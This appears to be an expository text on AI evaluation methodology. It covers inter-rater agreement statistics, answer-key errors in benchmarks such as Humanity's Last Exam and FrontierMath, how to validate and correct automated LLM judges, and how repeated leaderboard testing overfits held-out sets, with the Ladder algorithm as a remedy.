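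Krippendorff's alpha suits untidier data. In large projects each person may label only some of the items, and the number of labels per item may vary. Alpha compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement Dₑ that would result from pooling all the labels and pairing them at random:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Alpha works for unordered labels, ranks and numbers because the researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. Rare categories are still a problem for alpha, which is 0.80, 0.45 and −0.05 for the three example sets.

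Gwet's AC1 is an attempt to solve this problem. The statistician Kilem Gwet argued that people agree by luck only on items hard enough to make them guess, and that few items are like this when almost everybody gives the same label. For two labels, AC1 keeps kappa's formula but sets

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of one label. Chance agreement now shrinks as one label becomes rare, and the three sets score 0.80, 0.88 and 0.89. This is a reasonable description if the question is how often two graders give the same verdict on a typical answer. It is a poor one if the rare label is the reason for grading, since the two graders who never once found the same faulty answer get the highest score of the three.

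### Why labellers disagree

An agreement coefficient measures how much labellers disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. One cause is carelessness, such as misreading a date or pressing the wrong key. The standard check is to show some items to the same person twice. Granqvist and colleagues gave five researchers 30 answers from ChatInvent, AstraZeneca's research assistant for drug discovery, and repeated five of them. On average, the researchers gave the repeated answers the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Five repeats per person is a small sample, but if experts match their own earlier scores about four times in five, they are unlikely to match each other's much more often.

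Random labelling errors mostly make differences between systems look smaller. If each verdict has probability e of being flipped between right and wrong, the expected gap between two systems is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 5% of verdicts flipped, a true lead of 3 points appears as 2.7 points on average. Collecting more votes per item reduces this effect.

Adding labellers doesn't help when the guidelines are unclear. The five researchers judged 30 answers on scope, and the number each marked "below target" ranged from 1 to 13. Careless mistakes can't plausibly explain that range. The researchers had read the rubric differently, and Granqvist and colleagues found that the majority label followed the more permissive readings. Ten more labellers using the same rubric would only have averaged the same conflicting readings more precisely. The builder has to rewrite the guidelines and have the items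 labelled again.

An overall coefficient can hide low agreement on individual dimensions. In the study, Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for the completeness of an answer but between 0.12 and 0.27 for its relevance, clarity and scope. The four values average about 0.3, but when Granqvist and colleagues pooled all the scores, kappa was 0.54. Pooling raised it because typical scores differ between the four dimensions, and the pooled figure counts labellers' shared knowledge of those differences as agreement. The paper explains this effect and advises judging each dimension separately.

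Some disagreement remains even when labellers are careful and the guidelines are clear. Two editors may read each other's comments on a summary and still differ about whether it is too blunt. For matters of taste or value, the split among labellers is a better reference than a single label. If three in five qualified people prefer summary X and two prefer Y, the label "X" omits how close the split was, and a judge that prefers Y is marked wrong even though two in five experts agree with it. An automated judge could instead give the probability that a person would prefer X, and the evaluator could score it by the squared difference between that probability and 0.6.

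Factual questions are different, because a split among experts doesn't make both answers true. The experts need more evidence, and if they can't get it, the item should be marked as unresolved. In *HLE-Verified*, an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) set aside 689 of the 2,500 questions as uncertain, noting the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

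### When experts agree on a wrong answer

Agreement between graders can be evidence of accuracy if their mistakes are independent. If two graders make independent mistakes at the same rate and disagree on 10% of items, each must be wrong about 5.3% of the time. The majority verdict of three such graders would be wrong on only 0.8% of items. But people who learned from the same textbook, or who read the same plausible but faulty solution before voting, tend to make the same mistakes, and every shared mistake counts as agreement.

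Labellers' instructions can prevent them from catching some mistakes. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of whether models fall for passages that support a wrong answer, reports an audit of 150 items by members of the research group, with two people on each. Both approved 149 of them. But the auditors could see the official answer and were told to assume that the source facts were correct. The 99.3% approval rate therefore shows that the passages fit the intended design, but a false fact in the source would have passed. Even for the faults that the auditors could detect, finding one in 150 items is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

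In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They used a program to flag items where a trained model's confident prediction contradicted the label, then had crowd workers check them. About half of the flagged items were real errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. These errors could affect the choice of model because larger models were better than small ones at reproducing systematic mistakes in the labels, so a small model could outscore a larger one on corrected data.

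The error rates in some recent expert-written tests are far higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Human reviewers then raised the figure to 42%, and Epoch corrected the benchmark in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the hardest tier. Errors were about as common in the lower tiers (43%) as in the hardest (38%), but Epoch removed less than 2% of the lower-tier problems and 14% of the hardest, which suggests that mistakes in research-level problems are harder to repair.

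Humanity's Last Exam shows how a selection procedure can raise a test's error rate. To keep the test hard, its organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. But a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and that models correctly answer 80% of all the questions. Then 19 of the 95 sound questions pass the filter, as do all 5 faulty ones, and the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. The real filter was about as strict. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes.

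Estimates of the resulting error rate differ, partly because auditors counted different things. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found that the published literature contradicts the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers*). Phan and colleagues had several experts review each question in a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and let the question writers reply. Experts still disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. For the whole public set, the organisers estimated 15.4% after two rounds of auditing and repair. They describe all these figures as rates of disagreement, which is fair, because some questions draw on their writers' unpublished experiments and outsiders can't easily check them.

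Zhai and colleagues reviewed the entire set. Outside specialists checked every question, several AI models each attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and the in-house experts settled on final versions of 1,143. Many repairs changed only formatting or the explanation accompanying an answer, and the uncertain questions may be sound, so the low pass rate does not mean that three-quarters of the original answers were wrong.

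The changes in test scores give a better idea of how many errors mattered. Across the text-only questions, the seven models in the paper's results table gained between 8 and 12 points (its abstract gives 7 to 10). They gained 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer the researchers had changed. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions suggests that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the total. The models kept the same ranking, but the gaps between them changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Qwen3-Max-Thinking by 5.1 points on the original test and by 1.8 on the corrected one.

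This audit also has weaknesses. All the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, although Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its rivals. The use of AI models to find errors is a bigger concern. Most models did better on the repaired questions than on the corrected test as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the repaired questions and 29% overall. The selection effect would explain this, because an easy question with a wrong answer key passes a filter for hard questions. But the same pattern would appear if the experts had sometimes changed a correct answer to the one the models gave.

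An example from the paper shows how difficult such decisions can be. It concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each word. The question was what share of the draft a model should accept if it does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the two jobs run different calculations on the chip and produce small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who had run the software could defend the original answer, and the real fault may be that the question didn't specify whether it was about theory or practice.

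Errors in the answer key affect both scores and the detection of gaming. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that knows every true answer should score about 95%. A score well above that limit would suggest that the model had learned the key, so the error rate is worth estimating before any model's score approaches it.

### Correcting a frozen set

The best time to audit a set is before freezing it. Reviewers for *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* found that 389 of the 400 pairs they checked carried out the edit as intended, and the researchers corrected the identified errors before running any of the reported experiments. *MisleadQA* was audited after the freeze, so its makers disclosed the one faulty item and left it and the recorded model responses unchanged. That was sensible, because one bad item in 150 barely affects a comparison.

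When errors are too common to leave uncorrected, the maintainers can issue a new version and rescore the old systems on it. In the running example, model A got 400 of 500 questions right and model B got 415. Suppose an audit then finds 25 wrong labels. On those questions, A matched the wrong label 3 times and gave the true answer 15 times, while B matched the wrong label 10 times and gave the true answer 12 times. On version 2, A has 412 right, or 82.4%, and B has 417, or 83.4%, so B's lead falls from 3 points to 1. Comparing B's new score with A's old one would instead give a lead of 3.4 points. B's ten matches with wrong labels are also worth investigating, because a model that has never seen the key is unlikely to give the same wrong year unless the mistake is a common one.

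If only the labels have changed, the evaluator can rescore stored answers without running any model again. If the wording of a question has changed, the old systems have to answer it again. If some of them are no longer available, the fairest comparison uses only the questions that are the same in both versions. The maintainers must therefore keep the old version and publish a list of what they changed. Epoch AI kept the first version of FrontierMath available. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's copy of Epoch's posts, the company ran a selection of notable models on the new version. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

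It is better to save small corrections for a dated release. Phan and colleagues planned a separate edition of their test, called HLE-Rolling, for regular repairs and new questions, so that people who need a fixed test can keep using the original 2,500 questions. Scores on a rolling edition mean little unless they are reported with the date or version.

Label errors are concentrated in the questions that good models got wrong. Auditors who check only those questions find correct answers that were marked wrong but miss wrong answers that were marked correct, so their corrections nearly always raise scores. To measure this bias, auditors can also check a random sample of the remaining questions, with the models' answers hidden from them.

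## Checking an automated judge against human labels

Labelling outputs by hand is slow, so most evaluators use an automated judge for most of the grading and check it against human labels. The practice spread after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) reports that this work found strong judges could approximate human preferences in general chat, but that the order and length of the answers also influenced the judges. Since then, researchers have mostly worked on how much agreement with human labels is enough and how to handle the judge's remaining errors.

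### Running the comparison

The evaluator first fixes the judge's exact model version, its prompt, the information it receives and the form of its verdict. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical verdicts from an externally hosted model. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that three identical runs of one judge differed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs, so it is worth running the judge more than once on the same answers.

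People then label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, because labellers who see a verdict tend to agree with it. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt until its verdicts match 200 human labels has fitted the judge to those labels and needs new ones to test it.

The sample should cover many systems, weak and strong, and include enough bad outputs to measure how often the judge catches them. If 90% of answers are correct, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 wrong ones. If the judge rejects 16 of those, its detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The evaluator can label extra answers from those the judge rejected, as long as the calculation gives each of them less weight.

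TenetBench, which tests whether models help professionals to breach their codes of ethics, is a careful example. For each answer, the judge records whether the model did what the user asked, whether the content conflicts with a particular clause, and whether the model refused or gave a warning. The researchers froze the judge before any human labels existed, accepting that they couldn't fix a faulty prompt later. Three specialists rated 1,860 answers: 1,200 to requests that conflicted with a clause and 660 to harmless requests. An adjudicator resolved the cases they left unsettled.

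| What the judge recorded | Conflicting requests: AC1 | Kappa | Harmless requests: AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did what the user asked | 0.894 | 0.726 | 0.980 | 0.545 |
| Conflicts with the clause | 0.915 | 0.839 | 0.916 | 0.663 |
| Refused or warned | 0.926 | 0.880 | 0.977 | 0.695 |

A single overall number would hide the low kappas on the right, where one verdict is very common. Anichkov and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure before they had any labels, so they couldn't have picked it because it made their results look better. Kappa is still useful for readers who care about rare violations.

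A judge can agree well with human labelers because both were given the same cue. The judge and the specialists were both given two notes explaining how each request had been designed to threaten the clause. When the researchers hid these notes from the judge, about 13% of the violation verdicts in a sample of 300 disappeared. They also replaced the clause with one from another profession's code to check whether the judge used the clause at all. This removed 91% of its violation verdicts, which is strong evidence that the judge did use the clause.

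### Correlation, agreement and the human yardstick

Researchers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with human scores, but the correlation can be perfect even when the two never match. Suppose people give four answers the scores 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the judge gives 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The correlation is 1 because the judge's score is always half a point lower. If a pass requires a score of 1, people pass half of the answers and the judge passes none. Such a judge can rank systems correctly, but its pass rates are wrong, and comparing them with pass rates from a different judge would be misleading.

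Han and colleagues tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers, each of which three experts had also scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. Thirty-six judges met the first requirement, a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of them also met the second, which used Cohen's kappa to compare the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another.

That comparison makes sense because the same kappa can be good on one task and poor on another. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801, so a judge with 0.79 agreed with them about as well as another expert would. On a task where experts agree at 0.95, a judge with 0.79 would be clearly worse than a person. But the paper's dividing line between "human-like" and other judges is less exact than it looks, because it depends on the spread of only three kappas, one for each pair of experts. It also places a judge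 with a kappa of 0.780 almost exactly at the human average.

The result also depends on whether the judge has to match one person or a majority vote. Suppose there are two possible labels and three people who each give the right one 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. A judge would then match them at these rates:

| Judge | One person | Majority of the three | At least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
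| Always right | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Right 90% of the time | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 64% |

The second judge is exactly as accurate as the people, but it matches the majority label 3 points less often than they do. Each person matches it 91% of the time because their own vote counts toward the majority. The perfect judge scores only 90% against a single person, since it is marked wrong whenever that person makes a mistake. The last column makes the judges look best but is the least informative.

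The way human labels are combined can change how closely a judge appears to match them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. In TenetBench, 13.6% of the answers to harmless requests contained violations according to the adjudicated human labels, close to the judge's 12.3%. If the labels had been set by majority vote, with the adjudicator only breaking ties, the human figure would have been 18.9% and the judge would have looked lenient.

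### Deciding whether a judge can replace a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that compares an automated judge with human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. The evaluator leaves out one annotator at a time and checks on each item whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the others. The judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

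"Well enough" includes an allowance for judges being cheaper than people. Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge is closer to the others 14 times, Ann is closer 12 times, and they tie on 74. The judge leads by 2 points with a standard error of 5.1, which doesn't show that it is better than Ann. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge only has to be less than 10 points worse than her. Its lead is 12 points above that threshold, or 2.3 standard errors, so it beats Ann before any correction for repeating the test with other people. The allowance often decides the outcome, so a paper that reports a pass should state it.

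Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Their test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impossible in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by a tenth. If human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if the fall is significantly smaller than this at the 5% level.

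Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The figure rises to 47% when each judge uses the best of several prompting methods, which is generous because it gives each judge several attempts. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, and that the task matters more than anything else. They recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little human agreement for a judge to preserve. A judge can also pass against the whole pool of labellers while disagreeing with a smaller group within it, so they suggest separate tests for groups whose views matter.

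### What recent validations have found

Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used automated judges. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates they compared, judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of outputs, with a median of 83%. The lowest figure came from a task with four finely graded labels for medical terms, and the highest from a group of four models scoring multiple-choice questions against clinical guidelines. In ten studies that reported Cohen's kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. These are mostly not the same studies as the 13, so the two ranges don't show how much correcting for chance lowers agreement. One study that reported both measures had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

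Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) tested 21 judges on three public sets. On MT-Bench, the judges matched between 79% and 85% of human preferences, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap between the percentages and the kappas, can't account for all of it, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and the kappas appear to include.

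They found that a judge's rank on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. A developer who chose it for its chat results and then used it to grade mathematics would have had one of the worst judges in the study.

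All these figures describe averages, and single verdicts can be much less reliable. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took majority votes from panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks. The panels disagreed with the benchmark's label on 19% to 37% of items. Some of these disagreements are matters of taste, especially on Chatbot Arena, where the label is a visitor's preference. But the panel was also wrong 23% of the time on MMLU, whose exam questions have definite answers.

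A split vote is a useful warning, but judges trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, just as human graders can. Ba and colleagues therefore combined the panel's uncertainty with two other signs of possible error: judges whose confidence didn't fit the rest of the panel, and verdicts that changed when the researchers swapped the answers or altered the grading instructions. The error rate was 6.2% among the half of MMLU items with the safest combined scores. The best of the simpler uncertainty measures did nearly as well, at 7.9%, so an evaluator can start with one of those when deciding which verdicts people should review.

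### Position, length and model family

Random errors partly cancel over hundreds of items, but a bias pushes every comparison in the same direction. Position bias is the easiest bias to measure. The evaluator shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position half of the time. Norman and colleagues found deviations ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Repeating the test in the same order would not have exposed the bias, since Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, another judge with a strong position bias, both had repeat reliability above 0.95.

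Newer judges do better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same set of bias tests to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They subtracted ordinary inconsistency from the measured effect:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by simply asking again

If swapping the order of the answers changes 12% of verdicts and asking again in the same order changes 4%, the excess is 8 points. The 2026 judges hardly changed their verdicts when the answers were swapped. The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. All eight changed their verdicts after a swap. These models are 37 times cheaper than the 2026 judges, so they may become common. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional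 tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%.

Length bias is harder to measure, because longer answers are often better. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict and found almost no relationship for any of their 21 judges. But if longer answers tend to be better, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation, so values this close to zero may reflect the measure more than the judges. A more direct test is to pad an answer without adding information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. Judges that also read images seem worse affected. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them more vulnerable to padding than to a change of order.

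A padding test should include cases where the better answer is padded and cases where the worse one is, as the test by Lukassen and colleagues does. If the test always padded the worse answer, a judge that punishes padding would look unbiased, because its bias causes mistakes only when the better answer is padded. Always padding the better answer would likewise hide a bias in favor of padding.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This bias matters most when one company's model grades its competitors' models. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to score their own outputs higher. But in *Judging the Judges*, judges choosing between Gemini and Claude answers did not consistently prefer their own model family, although the original comparison had only 50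 pairs.

A judge that scores its own model family higher isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. Suppose a judge passes 84% of its own family's answers and 78% of a rival's, while people pass 80% and 78%. The judge's gap is 6 points and the human gap is 2, so the bias is 4 points. Li and colleagues describe a related danger in medicine, where a judge may miss an error because it has the same gap in knowledge as the model that wrote the answer. Changing the model's name in the prompt would not fix this problem.

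An easy way to check a ranking is to repeat the judging with a model from another company. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether 26 models encouraged unhealthy attachment. The ranking barely changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge instead (rank correlation of at least 0.96), so it is unlikely that a judge's preference for models from its own family decided the ranking. The result is weaker evidence about the order of models with similar violation rates, because the rates ranged from about 14% to 67% and judges can easily agree on the order of models that far apart.

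### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can remove their average effect from a pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate consists of correct answers that it rightly accepted and incorrect ones that it wrongly accepted:

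observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The true share of acceptable answers is then (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%. As a check, out of every 100 answers the judge accepts 95% of the 66.7 acceptable ones (63.3) and 20% of the 33.3 unacceptable ones (6.7), which add up to 70.

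Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a human-labelled calibration set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

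The correction makes the result less certain, because the two error rates are themselves estimates. If s₁ is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ correct answers, and s₀ the specificity, measured on m₀ incorrect ones, the standard error of the corrected rate θ is approximately

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + θ²s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀)/(s₁ + s₀ − 1)

where p is the observed rate on n answers. With 500 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the standard error is 3.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 74%. The uncorrected 70% seems to have a margin of only 4 points, but that figure ignores the judge's errors. In this example, the 3.3-point correction is smaller than the corrected rate's own margin of 7.4.

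The denominator measures how informative the judge is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the denominator gets small. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.5, dividing by 0.2 makes any error in the observed rate five times as large. Chance can also produce impossible estimates. With the original judge, an observed rate of 15% gives an estimated true rate of −6.7%.

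The same paper warns against applying one calibration to every model. Suppose the judge accepted 400 of model A's 500 answers and 415 of model B's. With the sensitivity and specificity from the first example, A's corrected score is still 80% and B's rises to 84%. But B's mistakes may be harder for the judge to detect, so that its specificity on B's answers is only 0.65. In that case, both models gave 400 correct answers, and the judge accepted 380 of them from each model, plus 20 of A's wrong answers and 35 of B's. B's entire lead comes from the judge's errors, and the shared calibration has increased it from 3 points to 4.

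### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average score directly. The judge grades every output and people grade a random sample. The evaluator then adds the average difference between human and judge on the sample to the judge's overall result:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample)

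Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 5,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, it accepts 142 and people accept 136. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is 3 points higher than the human rate, so the estimated human rate for all 5,000 answers is 67%.

Combining the judge's verdicts with the 200 human labels gives a more precise estimate than using the labels alone. If the judge and people disagree on 22 of the 200 answers, the margin of error is about 4.7 points instead of 6.5, about the same improvement as adding 170 human labels. If the judge and people disagreed often enough, adding the verdicts would make the estimate less precise. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by adjusting the weight given to the verdicts, down to zero if they don't help.

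The method works only if the evaluator chooses the sample properly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume that the choice of tasks or models to compare doesn't depend on earlier results. If the evaluator has people label only the answers that look suspicious, the judge's error rate would be higher in the sample than in the whole set, and the correction would be too large. Newer versions allow this kind of selection, but the evaluator must record how likely each answer was to be chosen.

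### Validating the judge for new systems

Validating a judge against human labels measures its accuracy on the kinds of systems and outputs in the sample. Even if the judge never changes, a correction measured on last year's model can be wrong for this year's. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 overstates a true rate of 66.7% by 3.3 points, reports a true rate of 80% correctly, and understates a true rate of 90% by 2.5 points. As models improve, they give fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept and more correct ones for it to reject. An evaluator who kept subtracting the original 3.3 points would make the newest model look worse than it is.

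The judge's error rates can change too. In one study reviewed by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with people about medical concepts fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. Models trained to satisfy a judge may also make kinds of mistakes that the original sample didn't contain. A benchmark can also gain new items after its judge has been validated. After the human labelling was finished, Anichkov and colleagues added 255 harmless requests to the part of TenetBench used to score models, and nobody has labelled the answers to these.

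The evaluator should therefore collect human labels on each important new system, but a small sample can miss a judge error large enough to decide a close comparison. In the example where B's lead came entirely from the judge's errors, people checking 100 accepted answers from each model would expect to find about 5 wrong ones from A and 8 from B, a difference that chance could easily produce. With only 500 short factual answers per model, it may be simpler for people to grade them all.

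## How repeated testing overfits a held-out set

Model B's score can be too high if its developers tried many versions on the test and released the top scorer. This is true even when nobody outside the evaluator's office has seen the 500 questions, the answer key is right, and people grade every answer.

Developers can overfit a held-out set even if they see only the scores. For example, a change might leave a model's ability the same but alter which questions it happens to get right, so that exactly one of the two versions is correct on 65 of the 500 questions. The two scores will typically differ by about 1.6 points, in either direction. A developer who keeps the change only if the score rises gains 0.64 points on average, even though the change is worthless. Later changes add less, because the version kept so far already benefits from luck on many borderline questions. But the score keeps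 rising slowly while performance on new questions stays the same.

Statisticians call the study of this problem adaptive data analysis. How bad the overfitting can get depends mainly on whether the developer chose all the systems before seeing any scores.

### Systems fixed in advance and systems chosen along the way

Take k systems that the developer fixed before the test, each scored on the same n items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result for this case. The probability that at least one of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

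2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

With 10,000 items and 100 systems, ε is √(8.29/20,000), or about 2.0 points, so with 95% confidence all 100 scores are within about 2 points of their true values. The margin is 1.4 points for a single system and 2.5 points for 10,000 systems. Adding systems widens the margin only slightly because it grows as √(log k/n).

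This calculation no longer holds if the developer uses each score to decide what to test next. The developer still tests only 100 systems, but the test items now influence which 100. A safe margin has to cover every system the developer could have tested. If the developer learns only whether each version beat the last, there are two ways to continue after each test, so 100 rounds allow for 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible systems. Replacing k with that number in the formula raises the margin from 2.0 points to 6.0. The logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the error can now grow as √(k/n).

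Exact scores reveal more about the held-out set than yes-or-no answers do, but the worst-case overfitting is still on the order of √(k/n) for k systems and n items. With 100 systems and 10,000 items, this is 10 percentage points, but the formula omits a constant factor, so the figure gives only the rough size of the worst case.

### An inflated score from feedback alone

Blum and Hardt showed that the larger error allowed by the proof can actually occur, using an example from Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests. Entrants submit answers for all the test items, but the public leaderboard scores only some of them, and the rest decide the final ranking.

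In one demonstration, an entrant answers a yes-or-no question about each item without knowing anything about the items. The entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that scored at least half, and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept was right slightly more often than chance, by luck, and the vote adds these small advantages together.

Suppose an entrant submits 100 sets of random answers to a leaderboard with 10,000 two-choice items and keeps those that score above 50%. About 50 sets remain, with an average accuracy of about 50.4%, and their majority vote scores about 52%. After 1,000 submissions, the vote scores about 57%, but it is still right only half of the time on new items. If the entrant had fixed all 1,000 sets in advance and never combined them, their scores would probably all have stayed within 2.3 points of 50%.

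Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 items, 4,000 of them on the leaderboard. The final entry's leaderboard score was strongly inflated, and its accuracy on the other 8,000 items was about 50%. Contest organisers often round published scores as a defence, but the method still works when the scores are off by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of leaderboard items. For 4,000 items, that is 1.6 points.

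In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that a procedure many analysts would consider careful can produce an even larger error than submitting random answers. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 variables and a label, all of it random noise. Their simulated analyst picked variables that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each correlation on the held-out data, and built a simple classifier from the 500 strongest that passed. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on this data, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set because the analyst had used that set both to choose the variables and to test the result.

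### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell developers less. Their algorithm works as follows, in terms of a score that should be high:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, say 2 points.
2. A developer submits a system, and the evaluator scores it privately.
3. If the score beats the posted best by more than the step, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and posts it as the new best.
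4. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old best and reveals nothing else about the new score.

If the posted best is 80%, a developer whose system scores 81.4% is told "80%", and one whose system scores 82.7% is told "82%".

Developers may submit as many systems as they like and choose them however they like. With high probability, the posted score stays close to the true accuracy of the best system so far, with an error of at most the order of

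(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The guarantee covers only this best score, which is all that a leaderboard needs.

Posting a new best score only after a large enough improvement limits overfitting because a score can't rise above 100%. With steps of 2 points, the posted best can rise at most about 50 times, and in every other round the developer learns only that there was no large improvement. A short list of the rounds in which the best score rose, with the new values, therefore captures everything the developer has learned. The number of possible histories grows as a power of the number of tests instead of doubling with each one, so the evaluator has far fewer possible systems to guard against.

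The cube root makes this a weak guarantee for small contests. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives a limit of about 11 points for 100 submissions and 10,000 items, compared with 10 points for an ordinary leaderboard. For 10,000 submissions, it gives 12 points, compared with 100 for an ordinary leaderboard. In simulation, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. A version of the random-answer method adapted to exploit it inflated the final score by no more than one would expect from the luckiest random submission. Each lucky record score makes the next record harder to reach, so few submissions reveal anything useful.

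A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically. It posts a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the item-by-item difference, which is about 1.6 points on a 500-item test where the two systems disagree on 13% of items. Blum and Hardt ran this version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm where it isn't needed.

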